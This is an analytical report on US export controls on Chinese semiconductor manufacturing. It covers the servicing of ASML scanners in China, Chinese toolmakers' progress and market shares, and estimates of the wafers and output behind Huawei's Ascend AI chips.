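In 2023, ASML's China head, Shen Bo, gave the most widely quoted total, which TMTPost (2023) reported as almost 1,400 ASML machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* says the figure includes measuring equipment as well as DUV scanners. It also corrects its headline, which came from a mistranslation. ASML was aiming for the capacity to make 600 DUV machines a year for the global market.

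| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All ASML DUV lithography and measuring machines, 2023 | About 1,400 | Shen Bo, reported by TMTPost and Tom's Hardware |
| Immersion scanners, 2026 | 343 | Shilov |
| ASML immersion scanners able to make 7 nm chips, 2026 | 270 | Shilov |
| Immersion scanners in operation, 2026 | About 350 | @lithos_graphein |
| Immersion scanners, 2026 | "Several hundred" | AEI |

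The number of ASML machines in China has grown since Shen gave a total. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that 59 percent, or about 247, went to China. If fabs retired few old machines, China had more than 1,600 ASML systems by the end of that year. Probably about a fifth of these are immersion scanners.

China has many more etching tools. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month might need 250 of them, so a national capacity of 2.4 million wafers a month implies about 6,000.

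### Who services them now

According to McGuire, all US companies ended on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 limits on US persons. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that Applied Materials lost $400 million of revenue in its 2025 financial year because it had to stop maintaining equipment for some Chinese customers.

Dutch and Japanese companies have mostly continued servicing Chinese fabs. McGuire says they still have staff at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that their work helps the fabs both maintain and upgrade production.

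ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, one of seven highlighted in its 2024 annual report. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure or SiEn, two chipmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. But ASML could still supply these customers from the Netherlands with most of what they needed, without a US licence.

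### Fabs that have already lost American support

Fujian Jinhua's collapse shows how quickly a new fab can fail. The US government restricted exports to the company on 29 October 2018, when its $6 billion plant was months away from full-scale production of about 60,000 memory wafers a month. The South China Morning Post's *The chip maker caught in US assault on China’s tech ambitions* reports that within a month, American suppliers' consultants and some European suppliers had left, and the factory was silent. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reports that production was due to stop by March 2019 because Jinhua was running out of imported materials.

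However, Jinhua also lost engineering support from its Taiwanese partner, UMC. UMC disbanded the team that was developing DRAM for Jinhua, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent there went home. Few companies could have started a memory line after that, even if their machines had worked perfectly.

In 2022 Huawei engineers were reportedly helping to refit the plant for logic chips, according to Lu in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, which cites Nikkei Asia. If so, Huawei thought the plant was worth restarting after four years under US restrictions.

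SMIC is a better test of how fast working machines deteriorate. According to McGuire, its 7 nm lines have had no authorised American servicing for about four years, but with help from allied countries they have kept running and their yields have even improved.

SMIC had a serious maintenance problem in 2025. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in May that an incident during annual maintenance had affected "the process accuracy and yield of our products", as The Edge Singapore reported. Newly installed equipment had also caused problems. SMIC expected the effects to last four to five months, according to GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025). It also expected them to reduce second-quarter revenue by up to 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*, but revenue fell by only about 2 percent. A lack of American engineers may have contributed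 to the problems, but Zhao's reported explanation does not include it.

YMTC's growth is harder to reconcile with rapid decay. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from its fab in October 2022. They are strong in etching and deposition, on which NAND depends, so their withdrawal tested whether the fab could run without them. Yet YMTC's revenue more than doubled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and its share of world NAND output passed 10 percent, according to a source quoted in Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. Higher memory prices explain some of the revenue growth, but YMTC could hardly have expanded its output so much if its machines were failing.

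No large Chinese chipmaker has yet had to manage without ASML as well, but Russian airlines offer a rough comparison. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them with parts in 2022, but the airlines kept most of their Western jets flying by stripping some aircraft for parts and importing others through third countries. Chipmaking tools need far greater precision, but a fab can keep using a poorly repaired tool if the only effect is a lower yield, whereas an airline cannot risk flying a poorly repaired jet.

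### The case for ending allied service

McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. If so, ending allied service would reduce China's existing output of advanced chips, which a ban on new tools cannot do. If service continues, McGuire thinks China may be able to maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future. AEI similarly warns that the scanners could stay in use indefinitely. The Chinese outlet ICSmart also considers the MATCH Act harsher than a sales ban alone because it would limit maintenance, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026).

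US officials made service and repair a priority in talks with allies before the December 2024 rules. Rhodium Group described their position as a bet that Chinese yields would fall to critically low levels without foreign help. The experience of SMIC and YMTC suggests the bet's success depends heavily on ASML and Tokyo Electron leaving too.

BIS would need a legal basis for stopping them. According to Rhodium Group, BIS cannot simply apply its rule on US persons to foreigners. McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP therefore propose using General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone from servicing or using an item subject to US export rules if they know it is connected with a violation. BIS would issue guidance stating that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired tools illegally, or will probably make chips in breach of the rules. Anyone servicing equipment there would then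 need a licence.

ASML exported most of its scanners to China lawfully, and the Dutch government might not accept this approach's broad presumption that other suspicious purchases make a whole fab off limits. AEI suggests restricting American parts and software used in repairs if diplomacy fails. It would also base the restriction on what a scanner can do rather than on who owns it, so that an unlisted fab could not maintain a machine capable of advanced production.

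Chinese engineers could still do some of the work themselves. AEI says fabs have upgraded imported scanners to make more advanced chips, which suggests their staff understand parts of the machines well. That makes a sudden collapse less likely than McGuire's argument implies, though upgrading a working scanner is easier than replacing a damaged lens.

### What China could learn from abandoned scanners

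@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks that ending ASML's service would help China in the long run. The post argues that ASML would leave behind about 350 scanners worth more than $25 billion, which Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, could then service and take apart. Aishengna would also get machine data that even the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its scanners. With that data, a Chinese company could build the scanner models it is not allowed to buy, and the export controls would become irrelevant.

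The estimate of the fleet's value is plausible because it implies about $71 million per scanner, which is within AEI's price range. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had reverse-engineered the company's EUV machines and built a prototype. TechSpot's *Reverse-engineering ASML isn't going great for China* reports that engineers broke a DUV scanner while trying to copy it, but the evidence for this is much weaker. A reader's comment on the article traces the story to one unnamed source.

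The Shenzhen team finished its prototype while ASML was still servicing scanners throughout China, so ASML's presence does not prevent copying. Chinese fabs own their scanners and could dismantle one now, but they are probably reluctant to because a working scanner is valuable and ASML might stop supporting a customer that tampered with one. If ASML left, fabs would have no support to lose, and they would give up little by dismantling scanners that had permanently broken down.

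A copied machine may not work in a fab. China's EUV prototypes had not yet produced chips when Tom's Hardware reviewed them in 2026. The government was aiming for them to do so in 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

The claim about machine data matters most to the argument and is the hardest to check. Scanners do record large amounts of sensor data, and ASML has good reason to keep some of it from customers. But the claim that a rival could use this data to develop a scanner rests mainly on @lithos_graphein's professional judgement. The rival would have to decode the data, work out how it relates to the design and then make the parts. It could not learn how to polish a lens from data on how the lens distorts as it warms up. Even ASML buys its lenses from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss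 stopped supplying them.

@lithos_graphein also assumes that China will not develop advanced scanners quickly on its own, so the United States can wait. That assumption is disputed. TechCentral.ie identifies Aishengna as the state-owned company reportedly already producing immersion scanners. Aishengna would learn much more from several hundred abandoned ASML scanners if its own machines work poorly than if they work well.

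The argument is more convincing about customers. According to @lithos_graphein, Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs. A Chinese newcomer faces the same obstacle as long as ASML supports its machines. A service ban would largely remove that obstacle, because fabs with failing scanners would need a local company to repair and eventually replace them. That company could also hire the engineers who maintain ASML's machines in China today. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that former employees may be at least as useful to a rival as abandoned machines.

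### Servicing that protects the technology

The House Select Committee on the CCP allowed for this concern by recommending that BIS be able to license foreign servicing, but only where the work is "necessary to and capable of ensuring the integrity" of a controlled item. It gives some lithography machines as an example. It does not say what would threaten their integrity, but tampering and reverse-engineering are the obvious risks.

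The exception could weaken the ban considerably. An engineer who keeps a scanner intact normally keeps it working too, and Chinese fabs need foreign help with scanners more than with any other machine. If BIS licensed ordinary maintenance so that ASML could monitor its scanners, advanced fabs would mainly lose Dutch and Japanese support for their other tools. These fabs have already learned to run many of those other tools without American engineers.

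BIS could instead allow ASML to inspect scanners, protect their software and take back used parts, but not to restore their accuracy. A fab would have little reason to admit ASML's engineers on those terms, so ASML might have to offer enough repairs to keep a scanner useful for 28 nm chips, while withholding the calibration and upgrades that help with 7 nm production. It could also use software to limit a scanner's overlay accuracy, as Lithos Graphien predicted it would do with new machines in 2023. But the fab would have to accept the update, and one making 7 nm chips might prefer to risk running its scanners without ASML's help.

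## Whether Chinese toolmakers could fill the gap

Chinese companies make some version of almost every machine on a 300 mm line. In cleaning and etching they compete with foreign suppliers for ordinary orders, while in lithography they are only starting trials. A ban on foreign tools would hold China back until the weakest of these machines was good enough. Opponents of controls think a ban would shorten that time by pushing Chinese fabs to buy from local suppliers, while supporters think it would lengthen it.

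### Progress by type of tool

Yole Group's market study *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* estimates that in 2025 Chinese companies supplied over 30 percent of their home market in deposition, in etching and cleaning, and in polishing. Their share was about 12 percent in implantation, resist coating and inspection, and under 5 percent in lithography.

Chinese toolmakers are probably furthest along in cleaning. Analysts put China's self-sufficiency in cleaning and photoresist removal at about 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*, an article based largely on Reuters reporting. The leading makers are ACM Research, which does most of its business in Shanghai, and Naura, China's largest toolmaker. A fab takes less risk with a new cleaning tool than with a new etcher, because it can usually clean a wafer again but can't restore material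 that an etcher wrongly removed.

Naura and the Shanghai company AMEC account for 48 and 47 percent of Chinese toolmakers' dry-etcher sales, according to the brokerage Bernstein. That would give each roughly 15 percent of the home market. AMEC announced in 2018 that one of its etchers had passed tests for TSMC's 5 nm process, and Naura has been testing etchers on a 7 nm line at SMIC. But a fab uses many kinds of etcher, and a toolmaker can qualify for one step and fail at the next, so this doesn't mean that either company could equip a whole 7 nm line.

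Naura also leads Chinese makers of deposition tools, with 65 percent of their sales, or about a fifth of the Chinese market. Its main Chinese competitor is Piotech, which specializes in thin films.

Chinese toolmakers' position has changed fastest in ion implantation. Naura booked its first revenue from doping tools in 2025 and became the second-largest Chinese supplier that year, with 27 percent of Chinese suppliers' sales but only about 3 percent of the Chinese market. Kingstone, in Shanghai, has been in the business much longer. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that China's share of the world market for implanters rose by 2.8 percentage points in 2025, after falling over the previous five years.

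Kingsemi is the leading Chinese maker of machines that coat and develop photoresist. Fabs usually connect these machines directly to a scanner, the most expensive tool in the building. A faulty coater can idle the scanner, so fabs have good reason to stay with Tokyo Electron. Skyverse and Jingce are the best-known Chinese makers of inspection and measurement tools, but fabs still buy foreign machines, mostly from KLA, for the more demanding work.

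It is harder to establish which node these machines have reached. Most of the companies say 28 nm is the newest logic node at which Chinese fabs use their tools in production, but such a claim may cover only a few of the manufacturing steps at that node. In late 2024 CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, described Chinese tools as almost entirely limited to legacy nodes, though industry sources said they had become more competitive there. The table uses the companies' claims as stated.

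| Tool | Leading Chinese makers | Share of home market, all Chinese makers, 2025 | Newest logic node in volume use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Over 30% (with etching) | About 28 nm |
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | Over 30% (with cleaning) | About 28 nm in China; AMEC claims 5 nm abroad |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | Over 30% | About 28 nm |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Over 30% | About 28 nm |
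| Implantation | Kingstone, Naura | About 12% | About 28 nm |
| Resist coating | Kingsemi | About 12% | About 28 nm |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, Jingce | About 12% | About 28 nm, for the easier tasks |
| Lithography | SMEE, Aishengna | Under 5%, mainly for chip packaging | About 90 nm; 28 nm on trial |

Tom's Hardware puts Chinese companies' share of China's lithography market much higher, at around 18 percent. This is hard to reconcile with CSET's figure of 0.2 percent of the world market. If China buys a quarter of the world's lithography machines by value, an 18 percent share there would come to 4.5 percent worldwide, more than twenty times CSET's figure. The 18 percent may be based on the number of machines rather than their value, and may include simple machines for packaging plants.

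The same distinction explains why estimates of the overall Chinese share differ. The 23 percent reported for 2025 is a share of spending on new tools, as 이 explains, while the 35 percent is a share of installed tools. The 35 percent is probably a share of the number of machines rather than their value, because new purchases at 23 percent could not raise the Chinese share of the value of all installed tools from 25 to 35 percent in a year. If both figures cover the same set of machines, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average import ((0.23 ÷ 0.77) × (0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.55). Scanners probably account for much of the price difference, since they are very expensive and nearly all foreign.

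### Is 90 nm still the limit?

McGuire's 2025 estimate that China could reach only about 90 nm with its own tools fits the state of Chinese lithography at the time. A line can be no more advanced than its weakest tool allows. Since a larger number means an older node,

node of the line = max(nodeᵢ)

where nodeᵢ is the newest node that tools of type i can handle. With every other tool at 28 nm and the scanner at 90 nm, the line makes 90 nm chips. The only 300 mm scanner that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, had offered for chip production was a dry machine of about that class.

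In September 2024, before McGuire's statement, China's industry ministry listed a domestic dry scanner with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm, which suggested that the limit had begun to shift. But the listing does not prove that the scanner is in volume production, and its overlay is more than five times the 1.5 nm threshold in the export rules.

Shanghai Aishengna's immersion scanners could narrow the gap much further. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the company had delivered its first five by the end of July. Three months later, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reported that the machines were not yet ready for production and that leading chipmakers might receive one later in the year. Either the first five were early test units or the report of their delivery was premature.

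The 90 nm limit for volume production on a line using only Chinese tools probably still held in the autumn of 2026. But most tools other than the scanner already work at 28 nm, so a scanner that passed its trials could move the whole line to about 28 nm in one step, unless inspection held it back.

The estimate also matters less than it seems to, because no Chinese company needs a production line made up only of Chinese tools. Under a ban, fabs would combine new Chinese tools with the hundreds of foreign immersion scanners they already own. As long as those scanners lasted, the chips they could make would depend on Chinese etching, deposition and inspection tools.

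### The new scanners and the EUV prototype

Aishengna was founded only in August 2023, but it has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up that began testing an immersion prototype in 2025, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Yuliangsheng is affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. Two state-owned shareholders in Shanghai provided Aishengna's registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion.

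The company aimed to build about five scanners in 2026, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, and about 20 more in 2027. Even if all 25 work, they would add only about 7 percent to the 343 immersion scanners in Shilov's count. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

A fab testing such a scanner first prints trial patterns and measures them, then checks that the new machine's layers line up with those from its other scanners. It risks product wafers only after these checks, and may run them for months before it trusts the yield. JP Morgan's analysts similarly wrote of the July news that building a handful of machines is different from building ones fit for volume production, which depends on overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

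Aishengna has published nothing about its operations, so outsiders can't tell whether its overlay is close to good enough for 7 nm multipatterning. A scanner adequate for 28 nm would still help advanced production indirectly, by freeing ASML machines from mature lines.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) is much more pessimistic about China's prospects. It uses ASML's history as its reference and forecasts immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. It then considers reasons to adjust those dates, such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's technical choices. The news from Aishengna doesn't refute the forecast, because five machines on trial are far from commercial scale. Twenty machines running well at SMIC in 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

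China's EUV machine is at an earlier stage. The team in Shenzhen finished its prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML systems bought second-hand. The Decoder reports that the optics have been especially hard to reproduce. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV about 13 years later. If China took as long from its prototype, it would begin volume production around 2038. It can probably go faster, because it knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it. But to meet the government's target of 2028, or even the 2030 date that Reuters' sources prefer, it would have to reach that point in three to five years.

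### Foreign parts inside Chinese tools

A Chinese tool may still contain foreign technology. Etching and deposition machines need vacuum valves, gas-flow controllers, radio-frequency generators and very pure ceramic parts, whose established suppliers are mostly Japanese, American and European. Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell such parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Allen reports that the toolmakers can no longer legally obtain either from the United States.

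SMEE says that over 90 percent of the key components in its machines for fabs are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The figure is the company's own, and a percentage of components is a poor guide to dependence, because a scanner with 95 domestic parts out of 100 is useless if the other five include a lens that nobody in China can make. In September, The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that China's answer to ASML relies on Zeiss lenses.

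Materials are a further weakness. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A fab with a working Chinese immersion scanner could therefore still depend on Japan for a continuing supply of photoresist.

How a ban treats components is therefore one of its most important details. If the United States and its allies stopped selling finished tools but went on selling parts, Chinese toolmakers would gain a large market and could still buy the parts they need to supply it. The committee's 300 mm proposal includes components, and the March draft of the MATCH Act would cut off Chinese toolmakers as customers. Either measure could reduce the output of Chinese tools just when fabs most wanted them. But parts are smaller, cheaper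 and easier to smuggle than scanners, and many have buyers in other industries, so this part of a ban would be the hardest to enforce.

### The requirement to buy half at home

Chinese toolmakers already have some protection from foreign competition. The Decoder reports that a permit to build or expand a fab requires at least half of the tools to be Chinese, and the authorities usually reject applications that fall short. The government has not published the rule. Officials would prefer a much higher share, and one of Reuters' sources said they eventually want fabs to use only domestic tools.

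The rule has exceptions for tools in short supply and for advanced lines where no Chinese equivalent exists. These must be important in practice. If a fab spends 20 percent of its tool budget on lithography and 12 percent on inspection, and imports all of both, it would have to spend nearly three-quarters of the rest on Chinese tools to reach half overall (50 ÷ 68 = 74 percent). Chinese companies' share of the national markets for those other tools is mostly between 10 and 50 percent.

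At least one large project, however, YMTC's third fab in Wuhan, has already passed the 50 percent mark, according to Tom's Hardware. NAND production suits the rule well because it depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. YMTC also tests local prototype tools quickly on its production lines, Caixin Global (2025) reported.

Chinese tools are cheaper on average, so the 50 percent rule would be easier to meet if officials counted machines instead of money. Other likely reasons the share of spending is only 23 percent are that many fabs now buying tools got their permits before officials began to enforce the rule, and that others have exceptions.

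### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

One argument is that export controls help Chinese toolmakers get their machines tested in fabs. A new toolmaker can't improve its machine without running wafers in a real fab, but a fab loses money when an unproven machine lowers its yield, so it prefers to let someone else try the machine first. As long as Chinese fabs could buy from Applied Materials or Lam Research, few had a reason to help domestic toolmakers.

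A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs like SMIC had preferred American equipment and would not really give Chinese toolmakers a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. An essay in American Affairs argues more generally that without US controls, Chinese fabs would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior local tools. It disputes the common view that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively.

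CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that the US government "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls made China's push more unified and urgent. Industry insiders in China also think the controls strengthened this push, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, published in November 2026.

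Yole Group puts the Chinese tool market at $46.7 billion in 2025. (Chinese customs data shows a higher figure, $51.1 billion of imports, probably because customs officials count a wider range of machinery and parts.) If Chinese companies had 23 percent of that market, they sold about $10.7 billion of tools, and a ban on all 300 mm tools would open the other $36 billion to them.

Allen, also at CSIS, rejects the premise that US policy determines how hard China tries. A government roadmap published in September 2015, well before the modern controls, set targets for chipmaking tools:

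- Chinese companies should supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes, and half of 90 nm lithography machines, before 2020
- they should supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes before 2025
- China should make its own immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030

Naura also received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad US controls. Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, industries in which China caught up or took the lead without American export controls to prompt it. Selling China the best foreign products evidently does not prevent local competitors from growing, and may help them learn.

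But the roadmap is weaker evidence than it looks, because its targets show what the government wanted, while the former Naura employee described what fabs did. China clearly missed the lithography targets for 2020 and seems to have missed the immersion target by at least a year. Those failures would be expected if fabs had little reason to buy Chinese tools until controls gave them one, but they also fit Allen's view that the machines are very hard to make.

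Whoever is right about 2015, supporters of a broad ban also argue that it would force China to replace every banned tool at once, whereas a narrow ban would let it concentrate its money and engineers on one machine. Suppose China has an 80 percent chance of making an adequate version of any given kind of tool within five years. If the ban covers seven kinds, and success with one has no bearing on the others, China's chance of replacing all seven in that time is 21 percent (0.8⁷).

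The real chances differ from tool to tool, and they are linked. Cleaning tools are already nearly adequate, while scanners are far behind, so for some years the outcome under either ban would depend on scanners. A shortage of one imported component could delay several tools at once. A broad ban adds difficulty mainly in inspection and in the most precise etching and deposition, and that added difficulty would matter most if Aishengna's scanners turned out better than expected.

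A broad ban would also shrink the customers. A fab that can't get inspection tools will not order etchers for a line it cannot finish. Chinese toolmakers' sales are

sales = what fabs spend on tools × Chinese share of that spending

A complete ban would push Chinese toolmakers' share of spending towards 100 percent and reduce total spending. Their share is now 23 percent, so if it reached 100 percent, total spending would have to fall by more than 77 percent before they sold less than they do now. Spending might eventually fall that far if few new lines could be completed, but probably not in the first years, because companies with scanners in storage would need other tools to go with them. On sales alone, then, opponents of a ban have the stronger argument.

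Extra orders help toolmakers less if they already have all the work they can handle, or if they can't learn from the new orders. Chinese toolmakers already have customers for ordinary machines because of the 50 percent rule. A ban would mainly add sales of tools for which officials now grant exceptions, which Chinese companies make badly or not at all. A fab that had to accept a poor Chinese inspection tool would give the toolmaker valuable experience, but the fab would have lower yields for years.

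A ban would not necessarily make the toolmakers more profitable either. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware blames this on local companies undercutting each other in fabs that foreign suppliers once served. The head of the industry's trade association told Yicai that dozens of Chinese firms now make the key equipment, with no major differences between their products. Shutting out foreign competitors would not end this price war among Chinese companies, though mergers might.

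### Market shares before and after 2022

Chinese toolmakers' market share has risen faster since the broad controls of October 2022. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) puts the leading Chinese companies' share of the world market at 1.2 percent in 2021, 5.6 percent in 2024 and 6.5 percent in 2025. The trend is more useful than the levels, because the article's figure for the whole world market, $41.4 billion, is smaller than Yole Group's for China alone. Allen put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6 percent in 2023 and noted that Bernstein estimated 15 percent. The 23 percent figure for 2025 comes from another source, so part of the increase may come from a change of method.

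Growth rates give less support to the idea that controls caused the boom. AMEC's revenue rose from about 610 million yuan in 2016 to 2.27 billion in 2020, or 39 percent a year. By 2025 it was more than five times the 2020 figure, according to Tom's Hardware, or just under 40 percent a year. Keeping up the same rate from a much larger base could be seen as a kind of acceleration. Piotech grew faster, to roughly 13 times its 2020 revenue, but it started from very little.

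Allen found a similar pattern in research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers, which grew very fast before and after the controls and somewhat more slowly in the last two years of the data. Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The controls may have made foreign help harder to get when enthusiasm for local tools was already near its maximum. Or Chinese fabs may have spent so much stockpiling foreign machines that they temporarily bought fewer local ones.

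Controls affect some types of tool much more than others, so comparing types should help show what the controls do. According to Allen, the complexity of a market predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls on it. The newer CSET figures are less clear. In 2025 China gained world share in the tools that fabs use, which the controls target, and lost share in all the main types of assembly, testing and packaging equipment, which the controls mostly do not cover. That looks like an effect of controls, but CSET also reports that China gained share in testing and advanced packaging tools between 2019 and 2024. The one-year reversal could just mean that factories outside China bought a lot of packaging equipment for AI chips.

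A September 2026 study of supply-chain chokepoints, reported by Hale (2026) in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, agreed with critics that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Chinese toolmakers very likely have benefited. But SMIC can lose more from having to use Naura's machines than Naura gains from the loss of an American competitor, and the controls are meant to limit what SMIC makes. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, allows for both effects, concluding that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership.

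None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Over the same period, China's tool market grew by more than half between 2021 and 2025, subsidies continued, and the government began to require local purchases. That requirement may be a response to the controls, in which case its effects are partly due to them. More recently, a worldwide shortage of tools has led Chinese buyers to local suppliers for reasons unrelated to US policy, as 이 notes. The figures also omit some of the most relevant activity, because Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries do not publish accounts.

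Even the date when US controls began to affect tool purchases is uncertain. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working on removing American technology, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. They were reacting to the US decision a year earlier to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. If fear of controls had already changed how fabs bought tools, comparing the years before and after 2022 will understate the effect. Years of public debate about a 300 mm ban would also have some of the same effect as the ban, even if no machines were withheld.

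The data are least informative about a ban as broad as the committee's, because no comparable ban has been imposed. The closest case is YMTC, whose expansion since it lost its American suppliers suggests that a determined company can replace many imported machines under pressure. But YMTC could choose which machines to replace first, and it kept importing the ones that Chinese companies could not yet make.

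## What the ban would change for AI, weapons and chip dependence

Supporters of a 300 mm ban want to limit China's AI computing power, weaken its armed forces and keep other countries from depending on Chinese chips. A country-wide ban on chokepoint tools alone (BIS's classes 3B993 and 3B994) would serve each aim to some extent, so the case for the wider 300 mm ban depends on what it would add.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips with immersion scanners

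The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm, half the 80 nm that an immersion scanner can manage in one exposure. SMIC does not publish its process, but the standard way to halve the spacing is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines that repeat every 80 nm, and an etching tool trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition tool coats the lines with an even film 20 nm thick.
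3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a strip on each side of every line.
4. A further etch removes the temporary lines. Two strips now stand where there was one line, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm.
5. The fab etches this pattern into the layer beneath.

The strips run unbroken across the chip, so the fab needs more masks to cut them where wires should end, and these cuts need accurate overlay. Fabs repeat steps 2 to 4 to halve the spacing again for the transistors' closely packed fins.

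Each additional exposure also raises the defect rate, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Defects spoil large chips more often than small ones. If they fall at random,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the example of a phone chip of 137 mm² with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² chips would work. This probably explains a change in Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese AI chips. The Ascend 910C has two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm².

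SMIC's latest process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

### How many wafers a million AI chips need

Epoch AI's example implies a yield of about 35 percent for the Ascend 950's dies and 18 percent for the 910C's. The table combines these yields with the usual estimate of whole chips per wafer. It also assumes that one package in five fails during assembly and that China can process 2.4 million 300 mm wafers a month.

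| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per chip | 2 of 400 mm² | 2 of 665 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Good dies per wafer | 51 | 14 |
| Wafers a month for a million chips a year | About 4,100 | About 14,600 |
| Share of China's 300 mm capacity | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI processors takes many more wafers than the processors themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026. It uses a forecast that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the output. If starts rise steadily and finished chips follow five months later, those 240,000 processors would use roughly 90,000 memory wafers. At that rate, a million processors a year would need about 31,000 memory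 wafers a month.

Processors and memory for a million Ascend 950s a year would therefore take about 35,000 wafers a month, or 1.5 percent of China's 300 mm capacity. Better memory yields would reduce this considerably. Nearly all the production a 300 mm ban would affect is unrelated to AI, and a government that wanted more AI chips could divert wafers from other uses.

### How many AI chips China makes

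The US government estimated Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The estimates may differ partly because the government was estimating what Huawei could make domestically. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls.

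For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips. Most of them use either foreign HBM or a slower substitute:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in the same year, and they are much more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's will have that of 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

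That comparison leaves out Google and AMD, which add to the American supply. It also leaves out China's Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even if Cambricon met its target, the gap between the two countries would remain very large.

### Memory or processors?

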